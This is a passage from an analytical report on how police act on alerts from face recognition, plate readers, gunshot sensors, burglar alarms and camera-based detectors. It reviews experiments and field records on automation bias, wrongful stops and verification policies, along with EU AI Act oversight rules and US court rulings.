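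Explanations did little to change how people used advice in these experiments. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants making parole decisions agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without an explanation and 56.6% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested several forms of explanation for predictive policing on retired police officers and members of the public, and none produced an appropriate level of trust. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) defines appropriate reliance as neither stubbornly rejecting nor complacently accepting an AI's recommendations. People who agree with an AI less often do not meet that standard if they are merely rejecting more correct advice.

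A camera alert also differs from the forecasts of future crime used in parole and predictive policing because an operator can check it by looking at the picture for a gun. This should make a false alert easier to correct, provided that the picture is clear and reaches the person making the decision.

### What a dispatcher's words can do

Patrol officers often get only a sentence over the radio, without the picture or the software's score. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested how such a message affects the decision to shoot. Serving officers heard a call from a dispatcher and then responded to a scene in a firearms simulator. In some versions, the person they confronted pulled out a mobile phone. Officers whom the dispatcher had wrongly told about a gun were much more likely to shoot that person than officers who had received no information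 about an object. Officers whom the dispatcher had correctly told about a phone were less likely to shoot.

The officers used information from a source they normally have to trust, at a moment when waiting for a clearer view could have been fatal to them. This was not automation bias, because no software was involved. The information endangered the person with the phone, but it would have helped an officer facing a real gun.

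This is probably the experiment most relevant to the last stage of a false gun alert, though it did not involve cameras. An officer on the way to Kenwood heard about a suspicious person with a weapon, much as the officers in the simulator heard about a gun. The main uncertainty is how well behaviour in a simulator predicts behaviour on the street, where officers may be more frightened but may also be able to take cover, wait for colleagues or talk to the person from a distance.

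The experiment also does not show whether officers would react differently if they knew where the report came from. A dispatcher could say that somebody has a gun, that a camera system has flagged a possible gun, or that a camera system flagged one but a reviewer found none. Evidence from face matching and aircraft identification suggests that replacing a human source with a machine might change very little by itself. Telling officers that a person has checked the picture and rejected the alert would give them a reason, absent in Taylor's experiment, to doubt that there is a gun.

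## What police have done with machine alerts

Hardly anybody has recorded what police officers do after behaviour-detection software alerts them. Mannheim kept no standard log of its alerts, Hamburg's police refused to let researchers watch officers handling alerts, and the French trial led to only a few interventions. The fullest records concern face recognition, number-plate readers and microphones that detect gunshots, which also alert police.

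An officer who stops an innocent person after such an alert may have believed the alert was correct, followed a rule that calls for a response, or taken the precautions that any report of a gun would prompt. Teaching officers to doubt the software would help only in the first case.

### From alert to street stop in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and raises an alert when two faces are similar enough. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, tested it in ten deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes in unusual detail how officers handled the alerts. Researchers joined the officers in the control rooms for the last six deployments and followed the alerts to their outcomes.

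When an alert arrived, officers in the control room, often a van, compared the two pictures and decided whether they were more likely than not to show the same person. If they thought so, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and asked for proof of identity. Officers could scan the fingerprints of anyone who did not show a document.

| Place (two deployments each) | Alerts analysed | Officers rejected the match | Officers lost the person in the crowd | Officers stopped the wrong person | Officers stopped the right person |
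|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

The review did some good, since 36% of the stops were correct, compared with only 19% of the alerts. Officers applying the balance of probability well should have been right at least half the time. With only 22 stops, the shortfall could be due to chance. Officers who were right half the time on average would do this badly or worse in about one in seven such trials.

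Officers stopped somebody on at least 47% of false alerts (14 of 30, assuming all 16 matches the reviewers rejected were wrong). The untrained people in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted a much smaller share, but the two groups saw different pictures, and a London officer could treat the stop itself as a further check.

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Officers sometimes radioed a person's description while still discussing the match, to avoid losing the person. Each time, somebody tried to make a stop, even when the control room eventually rejected the match. During the last deployment, officers began to intervene whenever those in the van disagreed. In Soho, one officer left the van to stop someone while a colleague was concluding that the ages in the two pictures did not fit. The person they went to stop was wanted, and the match was the only one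 confirmed as correct that day.

In Romford, officers on the street carried phones that showed each alert when the control room received it, along with weaker matches below the threshold. The police intended the phones partly as a second check. Officers with phones never rejected the control room's decision to stop someone, but they often stopped people whom the control room had decided to leave alone.

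Officers on the street, rather than the control room, made the decision to stop someone at least five times. Three of the people they stopped had been misidentified, including a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The other two people were wanted, including one whose match the control room had rejected. Overruling the control room was therefore not always a mistake, and an officer who can see the person has evidence that the reviewers lack.

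The share of false matches that lead to a stop depends heavily on how the two judgements are combined, though. If each reviewer independently accepts 20% of false matches, 4% lead to a stop when both reviewers must agree, and 36% do when either can order one.

Trust in the software probably explains some of the early stops. Briefings always told officers that an alert alone did not confirm anyone's identity, but one officer giving a briefing called the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers accepted all five alerts analysed at Stratford, and all five were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third deployment the researchers observed, and from Soho onwards they rejected 16 of 37 matches.

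Unlike most CCTV operators, these officers learned within minutes whether a stop had been justified. They grew more willing to reject matches, as one would expect if feedback corrects over-trust. Watchlists, locations and equipment also changed between deployments, so feedback may not be the only reason.

Officers reviewed alerts less well when they were rushed. At Stratford, the street officers stood so close to the cameras that a flagged person reached them within seconds. At one Soho deployment, the radio and tablets failed, and an officer left the van and chased the wrong person on foot. A later review found important differences between the camera image and the watchlist photo.

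Behaviour alerts are likely to create the same pressure to send somebody before anyone has finished looking at the picture. A fingerprint can quickly show that a face match was wrong, but officers have no similar check when an alert mistakes a hug for an attack. They may therefore take longer to learn which behaviour alerts were false.

### Ten false alerts in a year

The Met's alerts have become far more precise since those trials. The share that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records cited by the local news site South West Londoner. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, puts the total at 2,077 alerts over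 203 deployments, so 99.5% were correct.

A detector of rare targets can produce mostly correct alerts if its false alerts are even rarer. About one passer-by in 1,450 triggered a correct alert, and about one in 300,000 triggered a false one. No behaviour detector in the European trials came with evidence of a false-positive rate nearly that low. Behaviour is also harder to classify than a face, which looks much the same from one camera to the next, because a kick may be an assault or part of a football game.

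The threshold probably accounts for some of the improvement. It was 0.55 in the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the current setting as at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. In Soho and Romford, all six people officers stopped on scores above 0.60 were correctly matched, compared with two of the eleven they stopped on lower scores. But a threshold of 0.64 would have kept only three of the eight correct matches. Newer software may miss fewer people, and its scores may not be comparable. The number of false alerts doesn't show how many wanted people the system misses.

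It is less clear that the human review has improved. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, officers left four alone and spoke to six, which is no better than the 47% in the earlier trials. Ten cases are too few to show a trend, however. Officers may now question alerts less, because they receive about ten at an average deployment and see a false one only once in 20 deployments. The few false matches that remain are also likely to be close lookalikes.

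The force replies to critics that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts, that they spoke to each of the six people for less than five minutes, and that no false alert led to an arrest. In April 2026 it gave a newer annual figure of 12 false alerts from more than three million faces, again with no arrests. These results are good compared with other systems in this field, and a short conversation does much less harm than a search at gunpoint.

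The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met called the sample very small and said that demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether this imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 18 years of similar operation, compared with about once in 300 years if a third were.

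Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met made 962 arrests from its 2,077 alerts, so fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. Some alerts are for people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom police may want to check but not arrest. These alerts can be correct and useful, so a precision of 99.5% doesn't mean that 99.5% of the people flagged were fugitives.

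Arrest totals can also include arrests that the alerts did not cause. At the first Romford deployment in 2019, police arrested eight people, but only two because of a watchlist match. Officers pursued some of the others after they appeared to avoid the cameras, and found that they had committed drug offences.

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial in which London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. The trial produced only one false match, about the same error rate as the Met's, but facial recognition led directly to no arrests, so a low false-positive rate does not by itself make a deployment useful.

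### An officer who doubts the alert

The stop of Shaun Thompson, a community worker, shows that officers can act on an alert they doubt. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge station matched him to his brother, who was on bail for allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Holgate and Farbey (2026), the judges in Thompson's later case against the Met, record in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that officers doubted whether he was the man on the watchlist. The officers still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

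South West Londoner reports that the stop lasted 30 minutes, although Thompson showed several identity documents. The Met says all such conversations took less than five minutes in a later period. The force paid him a settlement. His remaining claim challenged its revised policy on where and when to use the cameras, and the court upheld the policy in April 2026.

Here the officers had the doubt that training on automation bias tries to encourage, but they still continued the encounter. They seem to have expected Thompson to disprove the alert, and to have found his documents insufficient. Many police officers would find it hard to walk away from a possible violent suspect based only on their own impression, and checking a doubtful match can be reasonable. Continuing after the check had come out in his favour is harder to justify.

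The Met may soon give officers on the street more of this work. According to a statement published by the London Assembly (2026), the force plans to trial handheld facial recognition, in which an officer photographs a person to find out who they are. The phones in Romford, by contrast, mainly relayed alerts from fixed cameras. The experiment with Dutch police by Selten and colleagues suggests that if officers use the devices on people they already suspect, a false match may confirm their suspicion.

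### Arrests after a facial recognition search

Detectives also use facial recognition after a crime. They submit a picture from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database, often of police mugshots. Detectives don't have to decide in seconds, so time pressure cannot explain what happened in many American cases.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases that led to arrests, and the records from 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

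These figures show that the practice is widespread, but not how often it happens. A department counts among the 15 whether it made one such arrest or dozens, and departments that share detailed records may differ from those that don't. Police can also arrest the right person without corroboration. In Florence, Kentucky, they made four such arrests, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty to theft.

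The Post found eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition search. All eight cases were dismissed. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, reports the newspaper's finding that police failed to check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five and ignored contradictory evidence in two. In one of those two, police arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery in New Jersey even though fingerprints and DNA pointed to another potential suspect.

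The case of Christopher Gatlin shows how a weak match can gain support without any new evidence. After two men beat a security guard at a station near St. Louis, a transit detective submitted a blurred picture of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. The facial recognition software returned several names. Under the city's policy, such results were "nonscientific" and officers should not base decisions on them alone.

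Police then put Gatlin's photograph in a line-up for the guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. The guard leaned towards another man, and a detective kept prompting him until he picked Gatlin. The lead detective later said in court that he did not consider this a reliable way to identify a suspect. The identification was the only evidence in the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, part of it because he had removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

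A line-up would be a weak check on the software's match even if police ran it properly. The software picks people who resemble the person in the video, so an honest witness is likely to find them familiar. The match and the witness's identification are then not independent evidence, because both depend on the same resemblance.

Trust in the software plausibly explains some of these arrests. The Post cites a 2012 experiment in which fingerprint examiners more often made false matches with prints that a computer had placed at the top of its list. Poor investigation is another explanation. Biometric Update, a trade publication, blamed both automation bias and "lax police work".

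The arrest of Jason Vernau in Miami supports that view. The software correctly identified him as the man in a bank's surveillance video, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud. Police accepted the investigator's explanation of the video without checking Vernau's accounts or the time of the transaction, and he spent three days in jail. A perfect face-matching program would not have prevented this mistake.

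The ACLU of Georgia, a civil-liberties group, has since described the wrongful arrest of a woman named Williams and counts at least 13 other publicly known cases in the United States. Some of the additional cases may be older arrests that only recently became public, so the higher total does not show that such errors are becoming more frequent. The count is also certain to be incomplete. An earlier Post investigation, which Biometric Update summarised, found that officers often used language intended to obscure the use of facial recognition.

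Reports on camera alerts can have the same gap, as SNCF's report of the person in the closed tunnel did. But a behaviour alert seldom leads to a months-long investigation, and it is normally about an event that officers can go and look for. Checks on camera alerts can still be circular, because the second person may be looking at the same blurred picture.

### Number plates that anyone can read

Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles and compare their plates with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Checking an alert should be easy, because an officer only has to read a few characters.

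In Roseville, California, officers' checks seem to have prevented stops based on misread plates. Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong*, which draws on police records obtained by Business Insider, reports that the police analysed 1,427 alerts from Flock Safety cameras in 2023 and 2024 and found that 71%, or about 1,000, resulted from misread plates. The software repeatedly flagged one innocent driver because it read a 9 as an 8. Roseville says none of the errors led to a stop or an arrest, because its officers must verify a plate independently before they act.

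Flock did not dispute the problems but called Roseville unusual. It said the city had asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company normally recommends, and was using older hardware. These explanations are plausible, since height and distance also caused errors in the French trial. Roseville still uses the system and credits it with helping solve crimes. Carscoops says it has reported on many cases elsewhere in which officers did not catch a misread plate.

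The best-known such case dates from March 2009, when a plate reader on a San Francisco police car got one digit wrong on Denise Green's plate, producing the number of a stolen vehicle. It was late at night and the picture was too blurred to read. The officers in the camera car radioed the number to a dispatcher, who correctly confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. That vehicle was a grey truck, but Green was driving a dark red Lexus.

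A sergeant who had heard the radio traffic followed the Lexus without checking its plate, assuming the officers in the camera car had already checked it. Several officers then stopped Green at gunpoint, ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a ruling in the city's favour and left a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful.

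Before the stop, the dispatcher checked whether the number belonged to a stolen vehicle, but this did not reveal that the number had been misread. The sergeant relied on colleagues at least as much as on the machine. At Kenwood, too, the people who passed on the alert seem to have lacked a crucial fact, that someone had already rejected it.

Roseville's record shows that officers can handle a very high share of false alerts without harming anyone, as long as they have a quick, decisive way to check each alert and use it every time. For gun alerts, they have one only when the picture is clear.

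### Microphones that listen for gunshots

Gunshot sensors are more like gun-detection cameras in the police response they require. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a loud bang, software estimates where it came from, and employees of the vendor listen to the recording before alerting the police. Officers then go to the location expecting somebody armed, usually without a picture or description of a suspect.

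Chicago's Inspector General examined the city's system, ShotSpotter, in August 2021. The audit covered 50,176 alerts that the company had classified as probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of these alerts, or 9.1%, and documented an investigative stop under the same incident number for 2.1%.

The 9.1% figure measures what police found, and the share of alerts caused by real shots could be much higher. A gunman may leave within a minute, casings may lie in the dark or stay inside a revolver, and a shot that hits nothing may leave no witness willing to talk. But a company employee's judgment that the remaining 91% sounded like gunfire doesn't confirm that they were.

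ShotSpotter replied that the audit did not reflect badly on its accuracy, which it put at 97% based on customer reports. Those reports are a poor way to find false alerts, because officers who arrive and see nothing usually can't tell whether the sound was a shot or a firework. Many errors would therefore never be reported to the company. Both figures can be accurate, because the audit counted alerts with evidence of a crime, while ShotSpotter subtracted only the mistakes that customers reported.

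New York City's Comptroller found similar results in 2024. In the months the audit sampled, police confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts. In June 2023, they responded to 940 alerts and confirmed shootings in 122 (13%) of them. Most of the others were unconfirmed, and police classified only 47 as unfounded.

The Chicago audit also found that some officers gave the frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area as one of their reasons for stopping or patting down a person there. An officer might reasonably be more alert in a place with many shootings, but if a building site or a fireworks seller repeatedly sets off the sensors, the false alerts make the street look dangerous and the people who live there are stopped more often.

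Camera alerts could be used the same way. On a map of alerts, a corridor where reflections trigger ten intrusion alerts a night would look like a trouble spot, and so would a square where homeless people lie down. The European trial records contain no example of police using behaviour alerts this way. Chicago's experience suggests that a large number of alerts can influence how officers treat people even if nobody believes any particular one.

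### Trust, rules or caution

The investigative arrests are the best field evidence that police trust the software. Detectives had time to check the matches and were usually supposed to under department policy, yet some wrote that a match was certain. The Post's records don't include arrests based on other weak leads, so they can't show how much the software contributed. If the same detectives would also have arrested a man because an anonymous caller named him, the problem is how they treat all leads. Comparing how often police corroborated software matches and anonymous tips, in crimes of similar seriousness, would distinguish between these explanations.

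Fussey and Murray's observations are better for telling whether officers acted out of trust in the software or because of rules, since the researchers saw the officers' deliberations as well as the stop that followed. When officers in the van disagreed and sent colleagues anyway, they did so because intervening was the practice. The court's account of the Thompson stop is useful for the same reason, as it records doubt as well as action. If the only record had been a log with the entries "alert" and "person stopped", both cases would have looked like blind faith in the software.

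The Roseville case suggests that a rule can also stop officers from acting on an alert before checking it, but the totals do not show what the officers believed. Officers who saw seven in ten alerts turn out to be wrong would probably have checked the plates even without the rule. A department with the same rule and far more accurate cameras would be a better test, because its officers would be more tempted to skip the check.

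Caution about an armed suspect is hardest to separate from trust in the alert, since both lead officers to arrive prepared for a gun. Taylor's simulator experiment showed that a dispatcher's words can lead officers to expect a gun without any software. In the field, researchers would have to compare how often officers draw their weapons, whom they search and how long they hold people after a machine alert and after the same report from a member of the public.

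Chicago's records might allow researchers to compare how officers behave after emergency calls about gunfire and after sensor alerts. The city's dispatchers handled both for years, and the city stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, so there is also a period with calls alone. The comparison would need to account for callers often being able to describe a suspect, which sensors cannot do. If officers behaved the same way after both kinds of report, over-trust in machines would explain little of the harm. The alerts would still have sent armed officers to thousands of places where the officers found no evidence of a gun crime.

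## Measures against false alerts and unchecked responses

American police have answered false machine alerts for decades, most of them from burglar alarms. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) puts the share of police alarm responses that are to false activations at 94% to 99%. Some cities stopped sending officers until somebody had checked the alarm, and their experience is the best evidence on what verification achieves.

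### Checking burglar alarms before sending police

Salt Lake City adopted this policy, called verified response, in December 2000. When an alarm goes off, a private guard drives to the building, usually for $35, and calls the police only on finding signs of a break-in. Police then treat the call as a top priority. Panic and hold-up alarms, which a person sets off deliberately, still bring officers at once. Blackstone and colleagues give these figures:

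| | 1998 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police responses to alarms | 10,542 | 9,439 | 898 | 803 | 350 |
| Minutes from dispatch to arrival, most urgent calls | 10:03 | 12:04 | 11:12 | 5:32 | 6:08 |
| Burglaries | 2,831 | 2,169 | 2,209 | 2,512 | 1,727 |

Police responses to alarms fell by 90% in a year and stayed low. Milwaukee's false alarms fell by 97% over two years, but those in Broomfield, Colorado, fell by only 7%. A senior Broomfield police official said the city rarely imposed fines and let officers decide whether to respond to alarms in quiet periods. A verification rule evidently does little if police keep responding to unverified alarms.

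Having private guards check alarms first did not delay the first visit to a building. Salt Lake City's police had taken 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm, while private guards typically take 6 to 15.

Officers also reached other emergencies faster, though the sources disagree about how much. The table shows that the response time for the most urgent calls halved by 2002, while the number of patrol officers fell. But nearly all of the improvement came a year after the false alarms had disappeared, and the city's main roads were widened over the same period. The Salt Lake City Police Department claimed that response times fell by nearly one minute, which matches the change in the first year. An early account from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing (2001) says they fell from five minutes to three, so it probably measured something else.

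The effect on burglary is less certain. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted mix of cities that had not adopted the policy. From 2001 to 2016, Salt Lake City had 560 fewer burglaries a year than this mix, a gap equal to 26% of the city's total for 2000. However, the city still averaged about 2,070 burglaries a year in that period, only 4% below the 2000 total. Most of the gap is therefore an increase that was predicted from the other cities but did not happen. Evansville, Stockton and Orlando make up 92% of the weighted mix. Blackstone and colleagues do not claim that the policy caused the difference.

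Opponents pointed to crime in the policy's early years. Voice Media Group's *Truly Alarming*, a critical press report, said that burglaries had risen by about 10%, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, an opinion column, said that crime was no lower after five years. The yearly counts partly support both, since burglaries rose at first and were back at their 2000 level in 2005. But 2000 was a low starting point, because burglaries had dropped by a fifth in 1999. A police official replied that the city had adopted the policy to stop wasting police resources, never to reduce property crime. The policy did achieve the goal the official described.

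Dallas introduced verified response for businesses in 2006. SecurityInfoWatch's *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy* (2007) reports that burglar-alarm calls fell by 45% and business burglaries by 0.6% in about a year, but the city council repealed the policy by 11 votes to 4. One member said he was worried about the 2.7% of alarms that were real.

The alarm industry's most serious objection to verified response in Dallas was about safety. In *Dallas Repeals Verified Response* (McFadden, 2007), the president of a local alarm association says that 90% of business owners checked their own alarms instead of hiring guards. SDM, a trade magazine, reports that one owner shot and critically injured an alleged burglar. The 90% figure comes from an opponent of the policy, but the danger is plausible. A city that requires checks should also make sure that someone suitable can do them.

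In October 2024, Seattle adopted verified response, under which officers respond to video, audio or eyewitness evidence of a break-in, but not to a sensor alone (Seattle Police Department, *Monitored Alarms*). *Seattle Adopts Verified Alarm Response, Raising Alarm Industry & Public Safety Concerns* (Bosch, 2024) reports that only 4% of the city's roughly 13,000 alarm calls in 2023 led to a report or an arrest for a confirmed crime. An industry group objected that the 85% of alarm users who have no false alarms in a year would have to pay for better equipment. Overall crime fell by 18% in 2025, according to the Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026), but a figure for all crime provides almost no evidence about the alarm rule's effect.

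The industry group prefers to require verification only from owners with repeated false alarms. Los Angeles adopted a similar policy in 2004, requiring verification after two false alarms in a year and raising its fines. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* reports that this roughly halved dispatches, a smaller reduction than Salt Lake City's, though the policy was fairer to careful owners. A camera network could likewise require extra checks for the cameras that raise the most false alerts.

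Weaker checks prevent fewer false alarms. Cities that made alarm companies try two phone numbers before calling the police had 25% to 40% fewer false alarm calls. Phone checks can fail because the person who answers may be out of town and know nothing about the building. Some companies have an employee listen to live sound from the site, but police in four places found that between 80% and 96% of the alarms verified this way were false.

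This evidence supports requiring a check of camera alerts about intruders or abandoned bags, particularly since looking at a picture is much quicker than sending a guard. The support is weaker for gun alerts, because the cities exempted the alarms most like them, panic and hold-up alarms, where delay could endanger someone. In Salt Lake City, these exempt alarms made up most of the remaining police responses, and about 99% of those remaining responses were still to false alarms. A ten-second look at a clear picture would remove much of the reason for an exemption, but the cities did not test that with their burglar-alarm rules.

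### Fewer alerts, and what they cost

Reducing alerts at the source saves reviewers' time, but it can hide real events. CPNI's *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017), written by the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, warns that many false alarms can make operators complacent, so that they ignore true ones.

A higher threshold can therefore help staff find more incidents even though the software detects fewer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of incidents, but staff have time to open only two thirds of its alerts. They will see about 60% of the incidents. If a higher threshold cuts sensitivity to 80% but lets staff open every alert, they will see 80%. Cannes may have benefited in this way when it raised its threshold, but it never counted the guns its software missed. A higher threshold can also lose many correct detections. At its current face recognition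 threshold, the Met would have lost most of the correct matches in its early trials.

Narrower detection zones work best in areas where nobody should be. CPNI recommends "sterile zone" detection for perimeters, where any movement into a marked area triggers an alarm. On a railway platform, moving the edge of the zone farther onto the track would prevent alerts about waiting passengers whose heads overlap it, but the software would also take longer to react to somebody climbing down. Plants grow and the sun's position changes with the seasons, so staff need to recheck the zones during the year.

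A minimum gap between alerts reduces repeat alerts without changing the detector. If a reflection triggers an alert every ten seconds for an hour, a 30-second gap reduces 360 alerts to 120, and a ten-minute gap reduces them to six. But an intruder who enters the same zone during the gap causes no new alert. A long gap is therefore safer for alerts about a bag that has not moved than for alerts about a door that different people use.

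Companies also sell a second model that filters the first one's alerts. Calipsa advertises a filter that removes up to 90% of false alarms. In the station example, with nine true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, removing 90% of the false alerts would leave 100. If the filter also rejected 5% of the true ones, precision would rise from 0.9% to about 8%, but the system would miss one more person about every two days. Buyers also need to know what share of true alerts a filter removes, since a filter that rejected every alert would remove 100% of false alarms. The two models may also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar pictures.

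Running the software silently first would show what problems these settings cause before anyone acts on an alert. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) describes a trial in Edmonton, Canada, in which police body cameras compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Investigators reviewed the footage afterwards. Officers received no live alerts, so a false match could not cause a street stop. The trial still raised objections about privacy and a lack of public debate, and it could not show how officers would react to live alerts.

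### Helping a reviewer see the cause

CPNI advises control rooms to automatically replay the five seconds before an alarm and the ten seconds after it, with the live view on a second monitor. This might have helped Hamburg's officers, who often couldn't explain an alert from the live picture alone. By the time an officer looks, people whose hug set off the alert may have walked away. A replay also gives the reviewer evidence that a single frame lacks, such as someone taking a dark object out of a bag.

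People also have to appear large enough on screen. CPNI says that an intruder must fill at least 10% of the screen's height for an operator to detect them, and 50% for an operator to recognise someone they know. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, a person at the 10% minimum is 108 pixels tall, and a handgun would be about a dozen pixels long, too small for many reviewers to tell from a phone. Software and operators may need different camera positions, and CPNI suggests considering an extra camera when one position does not suit both.

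Turning a movable camera towards an alert leaves its usual area unwatched. CPNI warns that an attacker could exploit this by creating a distraction, and recommends covering the perimeter with fixed cameras and adding movable ones. It also advises staff to view every part of a perimeter at least once every five minutes, even when software monitors the cameras, because a slow intruder may never trigger an alarm. At five seconds per picture, one operator can check 60 cameras in that time, not allowing for breaks and other duties. These checks keep staff from relying on the software alone, but they would be impractical for a network with thousands of cameras.

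*Human Factors Guidelines*, which covers the design of CCTV systems, acknowledges that the evidence for some of its recommendations is weak. Experiments on showing the detector's confidence, for instance, had mixed results. RATP wanted the cause of each alert marked on the footage, but SNCF did not. A control room could satisfy both by showing the footage unmarked, asking the reviewer for a first judgement, and then revealing the mark. This would take a few seconds longer, and a trial would be needed to find out whether it reduces errors.

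A second reviewer should judge the alert before hearing the first reviewer's opinion, preferably with footage from another camera. If both must agree before anyone calls the police, more real incidents will be missed. Two reviewers who each confirm 95% of real incidents would both confirm about 90%, if their mistakes were unrelated.

### Tests and feedback for reviewers

Real incidents are too rare to show how well a reviewer performs, so managers could mix recorded alerts whose correct answer they know into the live ones, much as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray screening. If a reviewer wrongly dismissed five of 50 planted gun alerts, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Planted false alerts would show how often the reviewer forwards alerts triggered by harmless objects.

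One risk of these tests is that a reviewer may believe a planted alert and call the police. The software would have to intercept the call and immediately tell the reviewer that the alert was a test, rather than rely on a later cancellation. Frequent gun tests could also make reviewers expect more guns than there are and forward more false alerts.

Feedback on real alerts should help too. London's officers began rejecting face matches after several stops had proved wrong, although other things had changed by then. For camera alerts, the patrol would need to tell the reviewer who sent it what it found. Recording errors can take too much time, however. *The consequences of false alerts*, a trade column in SecuritySA, describes a site where an operator had to log every false violation and spent virtually all his time doing so. It would take less time if operators could categorise obvious errors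 with one click and give written reasons only for doubtful alerts.

### Cancellations and the words officers hear

Burglar-alarm companies often cancel a request for police after reaching the owner. An evaluation in Memphis found that cancellations had no measurable effect on the number of false alarms police had to answer. In Montgomery County, Maryland, alarm companies cancelled 24% of their requests, which spared officers some trips but gave dispatchers more calls to handle.

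At Kenwood, the cancellation did not reach everyone who could act on the alert. A safer system would mark the original message "cancelled", block anyone from forwarding it as active, and notify the police dispatcher through the same channel that carried the alert. It would also ask recipients to confirm that they had seen the change. Baltimore County's retraining may help, but people can forget it.

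Dispatchers could also tell officers where a report came from and who has checked it. "A camera flagged a possible gun and nobody has checked the picture" is more informative than "a person with a weapon". Taylor's simulator experiment suggests that such wording matters, but officers might respond the same way to any mention of a gun, or take too little care when the gun is real. An experiment could test both wordings in Taylor's simulator, with a gun present in some of the scenes.

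### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not require proof that they avoid the bias. A company might try to comply by providing training and a warning, but these may not be enough. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson carried on despite doubting the match.

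The rule for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. Two people comparing the same similar-looking faces may also make the same mistake. The R Street Institute mentions a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail after a false face match linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Checking where she had been would have been more useful than checking her face a second time.

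These obligations were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these uses include biometrics and describes a grace period for some existing systems. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the obligations apply from August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

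Many camera alerts may fall outside Article 14. Annex III lists remote biometric identification and several police uses, but it has no general category for software that detects guns, bags or fights without identifying anyone. The two-person rule does not cover gun alerts, even though a false one may bring armed officers within minutes.

### Alerts as grounds for a stop in American courts

In the United States, police may briefly stop someone if specific facts give them reasonable suspicion of a crime, a lower standard than the one for an arrest. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), the Seventh Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider whether a gunshot alert could help meet that standard. An officer had stopped a car coming from where ShotSpotter had reported gunfire. The court upheld the stop based on the totality of the circumstances, including the alert, so the ruling does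 not establish that an alert alone is enough.

In *State v. Avan Rondell Nimmer* (2022), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took the same approach and also upheld a stop. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022), three justices went further and argued that police need less evidence when the suspected crime is more serious, and that a shooting in a residential area is especially serious.

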